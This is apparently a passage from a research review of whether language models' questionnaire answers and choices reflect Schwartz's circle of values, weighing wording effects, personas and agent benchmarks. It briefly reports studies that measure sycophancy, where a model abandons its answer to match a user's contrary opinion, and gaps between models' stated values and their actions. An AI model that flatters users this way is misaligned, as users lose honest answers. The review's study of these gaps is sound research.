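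The circular pattern of change is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose that each time people fill in the questionnaire, their ratings follow a wave around the circle, highest at one value and lowest at its opposite. Subtracting one such wave from another gives a third wave of the same kind:

*A* cos(θ − α) − *B* cos(θ − β) = *C* cos(θ − γ)

The changes will therefore form a circle whenever the answers on both occasions do, even if both sets of answers come from matching meanings.

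The stability of people's answers is harder to explain by similarity in meaning between the items. Bardi and colleagues cite correlations between repeated measurements of the same value of around 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years, in people with no major upheaval in their lives. If respondents picked the first rating at random and matched the others to it, their position on the circle would change each time, and these correlations would be close to zero. People who had been through more life-changing events also changed their values more, which the item text cannot explain.

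*Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports that children and adolescents whose values were disorganised at the start, with competing goals rated as important, were more likely to change their priorities later. The explanation from repeated conflict predicts this. Careless answering could also contribute, because careless ratings look disorganised and are unlikely to come out the same the next time.

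Most of this research compares people with one another, but Schwartz's theory is about conflicts within one person. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, applied unfolding, a method that maps people and values together, to five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. They found clear circles in all five, and the map represented most individuals well. So the circle isn't just a by-product of pooling people whose own values have no order. But similarity in meaning could also make one person's ratings fall gradually with distance from their favourite value, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either.

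*Within a person* can also mean more than one thing. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* distinguishes a person's general values from what matters to them at a given moment, and argues that each has its own structure and interpretation. A circle in someone's general priorities doesn't show that caring more about success this afternoon makes them care less about their friends then. For a language model, the motivational account needs the structure of what matters at a given moment.

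### Values in private messages

A circle that appeared without a questionnaire would avoid the problem of similar items. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, looked for one in 79 private chat histories supplied by 18 people. They split each history into conversations at gaps of more than two hours, scored how strongly the person expressed each of the ten values in each conversation, and correlated the scores. The average correlation fell steadily with distance around the circle, from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposite ones.

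Google's Gemma 3 27B, a language model prompted to act as a psychology assistant specialising in Schwartz's theory, rated all ten values from the same transcript. A message about looking after a friend could easily score for both benevolence and universalism, whatever the writer's motives. The instructions may also have encouraged negative correlations, because the lowest score was for expressing the inverse of a value. If the model treats independence as the inverse of conformity, the same remark will raise one score and lower the other.

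No human rater checked the scores, since that would have meant showing private messages to strangers. The participants provided a partial check by saying, before they saw any results, in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. Leaving out neutral answers, they agreed with the model 71 percent of the time. That is good evidence that the scores reflect something real about people's relationships, but it doesn't test the circle. One participant objected that the model had inferred concern for the group from a conversation in which he "just wanted to get things done". Koo and colleagues use the circle as a check on the model's scoring, which is the safer interpretation, because the result may reflect how Gemma interprets Schwartz's theory as much as it reflects the 18 people.

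### Whether the objection proves too much

The human evidence suggests a reply to the claim that the value circle in models' answers merely reflects how similar the survey items are in meaning. Embeddings predict much of the pattern in people's value ratings, and people's judgments of meaning form a similar circle. This can't be a reason to deny that models have motives, because it would be an equally good reason to deny that people do, and people plainly have them.

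People have motives even though the text of survey items predicts how their answers correlate, so the same finding about a model doesn't show that it has none. This doesn't count against the weaker claim that the circle alone is no evidence of motives. One can accept that claim for people too and lose very little, because we know about human motives from what people do and give up, and from our own experience, rather than from survey correlations. A model's questionnaire answers come with no such support.

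People and models differ in how stable their values are. A person's priorities last through two years of new jobs, arguments and moods, and shift more when their life changes more. A model given the same prompt 300 times may be more consistent than any person, but only because the same network is processing the same text. When the prompt contains a value anchor, it sets the model's priorities.

People also face consequences when their values conflict. An employee who refuses an order may lose a promotion, and one who complies has to live with having done it. A model can rate both freedom and obedience a 6 without facing any later consequences for either rating. Training could in principle have the same effect as repeated conflict in a human life, if it repeatedly rewarded one goal at the expense of another. Questionnaire answers can't show whether it has, because a model trained only on descriptions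 of such conflicts could give the same ratings.

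## What happens when the wording gives less away

If the wording account is right, a model's answers should become less orderly when the items reveal less about the values they measure. Song and colleagues tested this by rewriting two questionnaires and giving the original and rewritten versions to eight open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. The rewriting clearly made the models' personality answers less orderly, but its effect on their value answers was smaller and less certain.

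### Two measures of clustering

The questionnaires were the PVQ-40, which covers Schwartz's ten original values, and the BFI-44, a 44-item test of the Big Five personality traits. Each model rated one item at a time, once with the answer options in ascending order and once in descending order. Each model's score for an item was the average of the two ratings.

The first measure, η² (eta squared), is the share of the variance in these scores that the items' values explain:

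η² = 1 − (variation around each value's own mean) / (variation around the overall mean)

If all the items for a value get the same score and the values differ from one another, η² is 1. Random groups of items also have slightly different means, so their η² is above zero too. With *K* values and *N* items, the average η² for random groups is (*K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is 9/39, or 0.231, for the PVQ-40.

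The second measure is the spread of scores within each value. Song and colleagues rescale each model's scores to a variance of 1, compute the variance among the scores of each value's items, and average over the values. A result near 1 means items for the same value differ as much as items in general, and 0 means items for the same value get identical scores.

On the PVQ-40, η² averaged 0.526 and the spread averaged 0.60. On the BFI-44, η² averaged 0.492, against 0.093 by chance, and the spread averaged 0.59. The models varied a lot. On the PVQ-40, η² ranged from 0.715 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.200 for GPT-OSS-20B, which is slightly below chance. So most of the models rated items for the same value alike.

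### The same values in realistic replies

If a model rates the items alike because it has a stable disposition, that disposition should also affect what it writes. To test this, Song and colleagues used the dataset from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which was built from 104 real requests. Some came from conversations with chatbots, and others from an advice column and a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each request.

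The dataset's value labels come from people's reactions to the replies. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, and also filled in the 21-item PVQ. A reply got a benevolence tag, for example, if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with how much the raters cared about benevolence. Han and colleagues had first asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed particular values, but only 11 percent of those aligned with the intended value.

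Song and colleagues then computed the probability each model assigned to each reply. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score for the whole reply. A model with a strong disposition towards benevolence should tend to give benevolence replies higher scores across many requests.

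The scores showed no such clustering. η² averaged 0.04, the level expected by chance for this dataset, and the spread was close to 1. The models' rankings of the ten values also changed. Rankings from the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 correlated at 0.74 on average, but the ranking from the replies correlated with the PVQ-40 ranking at only 0.31.

The replies do carry some information about values. Song and colleagues derived the tags from half of the human raters and applied them to the other half's average ratings. This gave an η² of 0.084, which is small but well above the 0.023 expected with no structure. The models' scores with the same tags gave 0.022. Even in people, a value questionnaire predicts little about the reaction to any single reply. The partial correlation between individual people's ratings and how well a reply's tags matched their questionnaire profile was only 0.06.

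Song and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between people and models is also uneven. People judged a reply they had just read, whereas a model's score is the probability of producing those exact words, which depends heavily on phrasing and length. Dividing each score by the reply's length didn't restore the clustering (η² was 0.021), but it lowered the average correlation with the PVQ-40 ranking from 0.31 to −0.04. A measure of dispositions ought to be less sensitive to whether scores are adjusted for length.

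Some of the models would also rarely have written GPT-4o's replies themselves. Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies to every request, then ranked these by probability together with GPT-4o's five. GPT-4o's most probable reply typically ranked eleventh for the two Gemma models, behind all ten of the model's own, but first for the GPT-OSS models.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used the Value Portrait requests and three other sets of situations. Models rated prepared responses, chose between them, and wrote their own. The value rankings from ratings and choices had a median correlation of 0.73, but those from ratings and written responses only 0.43. PVQ-40 answers had almost no relation to the written responses (0.04, from 14 models). The low agreement between questionnaires and written text therefore isn't limited to reply probabilities, although how consistent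 a model's behaviour looks can depend on the task.

### Whether models can tell what an item measures

Song and colleagues suspected that the questionnaires contain construct cues, which are words or phrases that reveal what an item measures. For example, "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" plainly concerns agreeableness. One Value Portrait request tagged with agreeableness is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and nothing in it names the trait.

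To test this, they showed the models each item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of true matches a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. The average F1 was 0.69 for the PVQ-40, 0.83 for the BFI-44 and 0.09 for the replies. Always answering yes would score about 0.18 on the PVQ-40 and 0.12 on the replies, so the models did well on the questionnaire items but no better than guessing on the replies.

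A sentence embedding model gave the same result. It placed 78 percent of PVQ-40 items closest to the definition of the correct value, but only 11 percent of the replies, compared with 10 percent expected by chance.

Song and colleagues interpret the low score on the replies as a lack of cues, but it could also reflect how the replies were tagged. A benevolence tag records who identifies with a reply, and a reply can appeal to benevolent people without expressing benevolence, so a model could understand a reply and still fail to guess its tag. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues compared the tags with the output of five automatic systems for finding values in text. The typical correlation was near zero for all five, and they conclude that tags and text labels measure different things.

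Recognising an item also doesn't prove that recognition drives the rating. If ratings simply followed wording, the values whose items have the most similar text should get the most uniform ratings. Song and colleagues' figures for the PVQ-40 don't show this pattern. Across the ten values, the rank correlation between text similarity and rating uniformity, averaged over the eight models, is −0.08. The security items are the least similar in text but have the smallest spread in ratings (0.27). The conformity items are fifth in similarity but have the largest spread (1.38), perhaps because some concern obedience and others politeness, which Schwartz's later theory treats as separate values. Ten values are too few for a firm conclusion, and for some values one or two unusual models account for most of the spread. Still, the models seem to be responding to more than the similarity an embedding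 captures.

### Rewriting the items

In the most direct test, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items to remove the cues. Most of the rewrites replaced a statement about a goal with concrete behaviour. A PVQ-40 item about following rules even when no one is watching became one about waiting at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. "It is important to them to be rich" became an item about a bank balance that keeps growing. Such rewriting also removes sentences that models may have memorised, a concern Han and colleagues raised about the PVQ-40.

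| | PVQ-40, original | PVQ-40, rewritten | BFI-44, original | BFI-44, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items that the embedding model matched correctly | 78% | 43% | 77% | 48% |
| Models' recognition (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| η² | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.492 | 0.241 |
| η² expected by chance | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Spread within a value or trait | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

On the BFI-44, a personality test, η² fell in all eight models (*p* = 0.004), and only 37 percent of the clustering above chance remained. On the PVQ-40, η² fell in five of the eight models (*p* = 0.078), and 68 percent remained. Song and colleagues call the evidence strong for the BFI-44 and suggestive for the PVQ-40.

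The three models in which η² rose were Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B. The last two hadn't shown significant clustering on the original items, so there was little clustering to lose.

The weaker result for values may reflect a weaker manipulation. The rewriting worked about equally well against the embedding model on both questionnaires, but the language models' recognition of the PVQ-40 items fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the BFI-44. The models could still identify what most of the value items were about, since an item about someone who prays before big decisions and keeps religious fasts is still plainly about tradition. The PVQ-40 result is therefore compatible with both a real disposition and the models recognizing what the reworded items measure.

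The rewritten items also add new content. One security item describes a person who wants more spending on the army and the police, and another describes someone who votes for candidates who promise continuity. Many developers train models to avoid taking political sides, so a model might rate these two items differently from one about locking the door at night, regardless of how it rates security in general. A concrete behaviour is also narrower than a general goal, so not everyone who values independence will repair their own pipes. The same rewriting might well loosen the clustering in human answers, but Song and colleagues tested the new items only with embeddings and language models.

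The rewritten items moved the questionnaire profiles closer to the profiles from the replies. The average correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for personality. This is consistent with the cues having distorted the answers, but the individual correlations are imprecise because each profile has only ten values or five traits.

### Instruction tuning and personas

Instruction tuning trains a model that merely continues text to follow requests. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after it. On the original PVQ-40 items, tuning raised η² in every model, from an average of 0.417 to 0.613. On the rewritten items, the average barely changed (0.453 before and 0.447 after). No model's η² rose as much on the rewritten items as on the original ones, which gives *p* = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with four pairs.

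Part of the order in an assistant's value ratings seems to come from instruction tuning, and this part appears only when the items are easy to recognise. But models without instruction tuning also clustered the items well above the chance level of 0.231, and they clustered the rewritten items about as well as the originals. Training on ordinary text apparently also teaches a model to treat items for the same value alike, even when the wording is less obvious.

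Instruction tuning also raised the models' questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. The matching reply scores rose in seven cases and fell in five. The shifts in the ten values in the replies were similar from one model to the next (an average cosine of 0.78), but they didn't match the shifts in the same models' questionnaire answers (−0.10).

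Assigning personas to models produced a similar gap. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for example, a man or a woman, or a left-wing or right-wing person, and compared the changes in value scores with differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. The average cosine between the model's shift and the human difference was 0.60 for the PVQ-40 and −0.03 for the replies. The questionnaire shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to the variation between values.

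The cosine for the replies averaged −0.03, but it was −0.59 with male personas and 0.62 with female ones, and −0.69 with right-wing personas and 0.65 with left-wing ones. Song and colleagues describe this as a lack of coherent direction. The same pattern would be expected if any persona instruction moved the reply probabilities in much the same direction, because the human differences for opposite groups point in opposite directions. In that case, the models' replies would depend more on having a persona at all than on which persona it was.

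Rozen and colleagues obtained value circles with demographic prompts, but a persona can give a model's questionnaire answers a human-like pattern without doing the same for the text it writes.

### Why clustering isn't a circle

Neither of Song and colleagues' measures depends on where a value lies on the circle. If benevolence swapped places with power, η² and the spread would stay the same, because both depend only on which items belong together. The study can therefore show that wording affects how items group within a value, but not whether wording produces the order of the values.

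The measures also differ in that η² compares the items within one model's set of answers, while the circle comes from correlations across many sets. A model that gives every benevolence item a 6 and every power item a 1 on every run clusters the two values perfectly but leaves no correlations to map. The anchored circle derived earlier is the reverse case, with equal average scores for its values but correlations that form a perfect circle.

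Rewriting the items might weaken the clusters but preserve the order of the values around the circle. In the study of Russian texts, about half of the models' wrong labels were neighbours of the right one. If a rewritten benevolence item reads more like universalism, the benevolence items will cluster less tightly, but the item will have moved only one step around the circle. Rewriting would damage the order much more if it made models confuse opposite values.

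### An experiment on the order

No published study appears to have tested whether the value circle in model answers keeps its order when the survey items are reworded or translated, but studies of other questionnaires show how to test this.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. It measures how readily models claim different kinds of inner experience, using three forms of each item: the original, a paraphrase, and a new item about a different sign of the same trait. Across 41 models, scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 between forms, compared with 0.27 for scores on different scales. But a statistic for individual items was much less stable. It measured how much more the models disagreed when answering as themselves than when answering as a typical human, and its correlation with the original study was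 0.54 for the same items, 0.39 for paraphrases and 0.11 for new items. Rewording can therefore change how individual items behave while leaving the scales much the same.

Applied to values, the method would correlate each value's score on one form with every other value's score on another form. Shared phrases in the original items could then no longer make two values correlate. If the correlations still fell steadily with distance around the circle, the original phrasing couldn't be the reason. A rank correlation can measure this kind of decline. Koo and colleagues computed one for values in private messages and found −0.54 between distance on the circle and strength of association, over all pairs of values.

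Different changes to the items would rule out different explanations.

| Change to the items | What a surviving order would rule out |
|---|---|
| Several paraphrases of each item | The circle depends on particular phrases |
| Half of the items in another language | The circle depends on shared words |
| New items about different situations | The circle depends on the topics of the original items |
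| Pairs with similar wording but opposed goals | Models rate items alike because they look alike |

Paraphrasing alone would be a weak test, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. In *When Respondents Are Scarce*, Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026) replaced each item in three questionnaires on other topics with the average embedding of 30 paraphrases. The gap in similarity between items from the same scale and items from different scales was then 84, 107 and 127 percent of its original size. Surface features such as shared words could reproduce 76 to 83 percent of the original gap by themselves. Words and meaning overlap so much in ordinary questionnaires that either can produce most of the grouping.

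One paraphrase per item isn't enough. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares official and paraphrased versions of a 62-item political test in English, Spanish and French. The models' answers to the two versions were strongly related, but some differences between languages changed in size or even reversed when the wording changed.

The paraphrases also need checking. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol misread an incomplete survey question and produced five versions that didn't fit the answer options. When the prompt included the options, all five versions worked.

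Translation separates words from meaning more cleanly, especially if each run mixes two languages. An English item about obedience and a Russian one about tradition have no words in common, so word overlap can't link them. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) gave 11 models the same dilemmas in English and Russian, though it used a different theory of cultural values. The models' ranking held across languages and other changes of setting, even when absolute scores shifted by more than a fifth of the scale. Such shifts needn't distort the circle, which depends only on correlations. But translation doesn't remove semantic similarity, because a good multilingual embedding places translations close together.

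The most informative pairs of items would have similar wording but opposed goals. For example, the invented items "He wants to decide for himself what the rules should be" and "He wants the rules to decide for him what he should do" share 9 of their 13 distinct words, but the first expresses self-direction and the second conformity. A second kind of pair would have different wording but compatible goals. "He wants to rise to the top of his profession" and "He likes it when others do as he says" share only the word "he", yet their goals are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. If a model's ratings follow the wording, the first pair should correlate positively and the second hardly at all. If they follow the compatibility of the goals, the first pair should correlate negatively and the second positively.

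*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) provides some evidence that word overlap affects ratings. It reports that models simulating survey respondents tend to settle on a rating early and reuse it for items that share words, even when the items measure different things. The experiment should therefore present the items both together and one at a time, as Rozen and colleagues did with the two Llama models.

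Reversed items would be a useful addition to the PVQ, which has none. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares 56 models' answers to opposing personality items such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Among people, agreement with the two kinds of item was negatively correlated, with values from −0.69 to −0.82 for the five traits. Among models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, because some models chose higher ratings than others overall. Centring PVQ scores removes a uniform tendency to choose higher ratings, so that tendency can't explain the circle. But if a model gives similar ratings to "It is important to him to obey" and "It is unimportant to him to obey", it is responding more to the topic or the scale than to the goal.

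A model could pass all these tests by understanding which goals conflict, without holding any of those goals. Passing them would therefore rule out only the cruder versions of the claim that the value circle reflects the wording of the items.

Human respondents should also answer every version. If their circle weakened as much as the models' did, the new items would just be worse measures of values. If it stayed intact while the models' circle broke up, the models' circle would have depended on wording that people don't need.

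## Whether the circle extends to choices and trade-offs

When researchers ask a language model to play a person who holds a certain value, it also makes many of the choices that such people make. When they are given no role, some models have fairly steady priorities, but there is little evidence that these priorities follow the value circle.

### What a choice can show

Someone who rates both freedom and obedience a 6 still has to either obey an order or refuse it. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues note in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019) that a single act can't promote opposing values.

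The motivational account therefore predicts that a behaviour's correlations with the values form a wave. If the behaviour best serves the value at angle θ_b, its correlation with value *j* should be roughly

*r*ⱼ = *A* cos(θⱼ − θ_b)

where *A* is how strongly values affect that behaviour at all. People who value universalism should give more to strangers, people who value power should give less, and people who value stimulation or tradition, about a quarter of the way round, should be near the average.

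Human behaviour broadly fits the value circle. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) studied 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States, who reported their values and rated their own behaviour and a partner's. Values on one side of the circle promoted a behaviour, and those on the other side inhibited it.

If the wording account is right, choices should produce the same wave only when their descriptions resemble the description of a value. The most informative choices therefore share little meaning with the value items or with anything else in the prompt. A test that allows only one answer makes one value lose whenever another gains, much as centring makes some correlations negative in any data, so it also matters which values lose.

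### Seven models playing ten kinds of person

In the largest test, *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera put more than five million questions to seven open-weight models. (Rozen also led the earlier study of value anchor prompts.) They wrote one prompt for each of Schwartz's ten original values. The prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then covers status, prestige and control over people and resources. Each model answered the PVQ-40 and five questionnaires about behaviour and personality, 100 times under each prompt.

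The researchers compared each model's value map with the human map and scored it as 100 × (1 − Procrustes misfit). With the ten prompts weighted equally, the scores ran from 74 to 84. In a real population, about 53 percent of people have no single dominant value, so the researchers then tried to imitate one by using runs without a value prompt to represent those people. This raised the scores to between 77 and 88. The misfits of the anchored models of Rozen and colleagues convert to similar scores, from 77 to 90.

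Yehudai and colleagues conclude that an unprompted model best represents a person without a dominant value. The evidence is thin, because the average score fell only from 82.8 with unprompted runs to 81.8 when the researchers instead divided that 53 percent evenly among the ten value prompts.

For the behaviour tests, they correlated each value with each behaviour and measured how well the resulting table matched the one from human studies, with 1 being a perfect match. The figures below are for the simulated population that included unprompted runs.

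| Questionnaire | What it asks | Average match | Range over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels or give them to a partner, with another 15 going to a social cause | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often one did each of 85 things in the past year | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Big Five personality | Agreement with 60 self-descriptions | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
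| Donation causes | How likely one is to give to each of nine kinds of cause | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| Prosocialness | How often one helps, shares with and cares for others | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |

The high figure for the charity game is uncertain. The game gives only one or two correlations per value, so the match is calculated from ten or twenty pairs of numbers. With ten independent pairs, the usual 95 percent interval around 0.78 runs from about 0.30 to 0.95. The human data come from 46 business students, too few to estimate any one correlation precisely. The paper marks nearly every match as significant, but its test treats 100 resamples of the simulated data as separate observations, so almost any match would come out significant with enough resampling.

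All five tests are questionnaires, too. No money changes hands in the charity game, and a model has no past year to report on.

Yehudai and colleagues also gave the value and behaviour questionnaires independently, so the ratings and choices have only the prompt in common. The earlier derivation for anchored ratings therefore applies to choices too. If a model's tendency to make a choice rises and falls as a wave round the circle of prompts, that choice's correlations with the values will follow the same wave. To produce this pattern, the model only has to predict what each kind of person would do.

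### How much the prompts give away

Some prompts nearly name the answers. The universalism prompt mentions "environmental protection", and one of the nine donation causes is environmental organisations. The tradition prompt mentions religion and being devout, and another cause is religious organisations. The benevolence prompt includes "being helpful", which is much of what the prosocialness questionnaire measures.

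Those two questionnaires have the lowest matches, while the charity game, which repeats little of the prompts' wording, has the highest. A simple version of the wording account would predict the reverse. One possible reason is that models exaggerate the obvious links. Someone who cares about nature may still give nothing to environmental groups, but a model playing that person probably answers on nearly every run that it would give. The charity game requires only a rough ordering from generous to selfish, which any competent reader could work out from the prompts.

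The everyday behaviour questionnaire has another kind of overlap. Its 19 groups of behaviours correspond to Schwartz's 19 refined values, so in a table of ten values and 19 behaviours, 19 of the 190 entries pair a behaviour with the value it was chosen to express. Suppose those entries are 0.4 in both the human and the model table, and the rest are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two tables would still correlate at about 0.62. A better test of the circle would compare only the other 171 entries.

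The expected oppositions were less consistent when the prompt gave only a value's name. The fuller descriptions may work better because they give a model more text to match. But some of the names are also unclear, and models seldom used the label "universalism" correctly in the study of Russian texts.

In another variation, the researchers replaced the value prompt with a PVQ-40 that a value-prompted model had already filled out. The average match with people fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but the change varied greatly by model. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0.66 to 0.68, while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can evidently infer a person's priorities from ratings and apply them to new questions. However, this variation doesn't reduce the shared meaning between the prompt and the questions, since the prompt now contains the text of 40 value items.

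The result least open to the semantic-similarity objection comes from yes-or-no statements about politics, religion, ethics and personality, including one about following a favourite sports team. Prompts for conservation and for openness to change produced opposite patterns of agreement, as did prompts for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The prompts therefore affected answers on topics they don't mention. This is a weak test of the circle, though, because four groups can form opposing pairs in only three ways.

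### Tasks farther from the prompt

A persona has much less effect when the model isn't asked what the person is like. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, told 12 models to be agreeable, then measured sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again, preceded by a user's contrary opinion, and could keep or change its answer. The models were also given a persona with strong self-control and played a card game in which turning over more cards brings more risk.

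The personas showed clearly in the questionnaires but barely in the tasks. In a regression predicting from the scores whether a model had the agreeable persona, the coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. One of three ways of writing the persona had a significant effect on sycophancy, but none affected risk-taking. Without personas, only about 24 percent of the links between self-reported traits and task behaviour were significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

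These are personality traits rather than values, and even in people, agreeableness may have only a modest effect on any one task. Still, the contrast with the charity game suggests that a persona mainly affects answers that a reader could deduce from it.

*Knowing But Not Doing* tests whether models can recognise a value separately from whether they can play someone who holds it. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions written to express different values. When they named a value and asked for the action that best fitted it, four models chose correctly 88.7 percent of the time on average. When they told the models to be a person who strongly holds the value, accuracy fell by up to 6.6 percent.

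The paper calls this role-play resistance, but the lower score might be more realistic. A person who cares greatly about achievement also cares about other things, and won't choose the most ambitious option every time.

### Choices without a role

An early study seemed to find a close link between models' values and choices without assigning the models a human persona. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-RR to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. They asked each model how well every item described the personality its creators wanted it to have. They then posed two mental health dilemmas, one between universalism and power and one between self-direction and tradition. All 80 answers to the dilemmas agreed with the models' value profiles.

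The score of eighty out of eighty is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the answers test only two predictions. The researchers gave each dilemma to each of four models ten times and made the same prediction for all four. A model that always gave the socially approved answer would probably have scored just as well.

The ratings themselves didn't form a good circle. Benevolence and conformity are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, as are self-direction and stimulation, but across the 40 completed questionnaires the first pair correlated at −0.55 and the second at −0.47. The paper lists the correlation between benevolence and conformity among those that resemble Schwartz's model. It also warns that the models "do not actually possess human-like values".

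A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, uses far more choices. Its author, who signs as Tim, took 43,960 chat questions from *Stress testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025). Each question brings two of 3,302 values into play, such as "copyright respect" or "structured evaluation", and a grading model scores how far the answer expresses each one. Tim gave every value a strength θ and fitted the strengths so that value *i* beats value *j* with probability

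*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

with a correction for questions phrased to favour one side. The resulting rankings predicted the winner on new questions 62.4 percent of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88.1 percent for xAI's Grok-4, where chance is 50.

The rankings also partly predicted behaviour in longer conversations. Tim tested four of the more predictable models on 20 pairs of values, choosing pairs on which the models had strong preferences. The results were above chance, but weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, whose preferences were milder. For example, the strengths of "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" differed by 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini, which implies that it would choose the stronger value 85 percent of the time. The difference for Grok-4 was 7.10, which implies more than 99.9 percent.

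Refusals were different, because when Tim reworded borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values, the model generally didn't become more willing to answer. Tim suggests that training may create something like hard rules that override other values. The samples are small, and Tim describes the post as an interim note.

These rankings are evidence that some models have priorities even when they are not given a role to play. They cannot show whether the values form a circle, because the method places all the values on a single line from strongest to weakest.

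*Knowing But Not Doing* also tested ten models without naming a value. The correlation between their PVQ-40 scores and how often they chose each value's action averaged only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 people, so the link between questionnaire and choice is weak in people too. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, report substantial gaps between stated values and actions in six models. In one example, a model rejected social power as a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

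The ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair and 0.99 with the average person's choices. Much of this agreement may arise because some options are simply better than others. If the action written to represent power is usually bad advice, nearly everyone will avoid it, whatever they value. Because the models differ so little, comparing them can't show whether their choices follow the circle.

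### Agents in simulated workplaces

The most realistic choices come from agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task. For *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 4,335 tasks that each set two values against each other without naming the conflict. They ran 14 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used a language model to score the record of each agent's actions. This comes close to the evidence the motivational account requires, because there is no persona and the values show only in what the agent does.

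Of the ten Schwartz values, security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49) had the highest average scores, and benevolence (5.23), stimulation (5.00) and hedonism (4.96) had the lowest. The scores don't seem to rise and fall just once around the circle. Security and self-direction lie on opposing sides but score almost the same, while benevolence scores far below its neighbour universalism, and stimulation far below its neighbour self-direction.

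The tasks could explain this pattern. An agent that checks its work and proceeds without asking for help will probably score well on security and self-direction, and both habits are part of being competent with software. Few of these tasks offer much opportunity for pleasure or excitement. The averages also combine 14 models, each of which might have a more orderly profile.

The scores also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh of the ten values in a basic harness and second in one called OpenClaw. OpenClaw raised the conformity score of all three models that Dong and colleagues tested with it. Stimulation, which lies on the opposing side of the circle, fell in two of them and rose in the third. This supports the circle only slightly, because if a rise and a fall were equally likely, stimulation would fall in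 at least two of three models half the time.

### Ranking 140 statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a Q-sort to force people and models to make the same trade-offs. In a Q-sort, respondents place statements in columns of fixed size. Here they sorted 140 moral statements, based mainly on Schwartz's nineteen values, into nine columns from −4 to +4. Each end column held only eight statements, so respondents could not rate everything as important.

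Thirty-five people completed the task, and the researchers reduced their answers to three typical viewpoints, which they called empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Twelve models each ranked the same statements without an assigned role, ten times at each of two temperatures, for 240 rankings in all.

The models' arrangements of the statements hardly resembled the human one. Their Procrustes similarity to it ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. Because the method picks the best rotation, two unrelated arrangements would score roughly 0.1, so several models did no better than chance. The models' distances between statements correlated with the human distances at −0.04 to 0.18.

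The models may still have an organised set of values despite these figures, because the differences the analysis relies on may be mostly noise. As with the basic prompt of Rozen and colleagues, each model's arrangement comes from differences between repeated runs of one prompt. Two Qwen models gave identical sorts every time, leaving no differences to analyse. This consistency doesn't necessarily reflect firm values, since a model that returned the statements in the order it received them would be just as consistent.

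Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem with a simpler comparison, between each model's average sort and the human viewpoint closest to it. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. This suggests that models and people rank the statements differently, unless the models can't do the task well. Ranking 140 statements in one answer is difficult, and when the researchers paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

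The study also compares the models with these 35 people's viewpoints rather than with Schwartz's circle, and its authors don't claim that the sorts predict behaviour.

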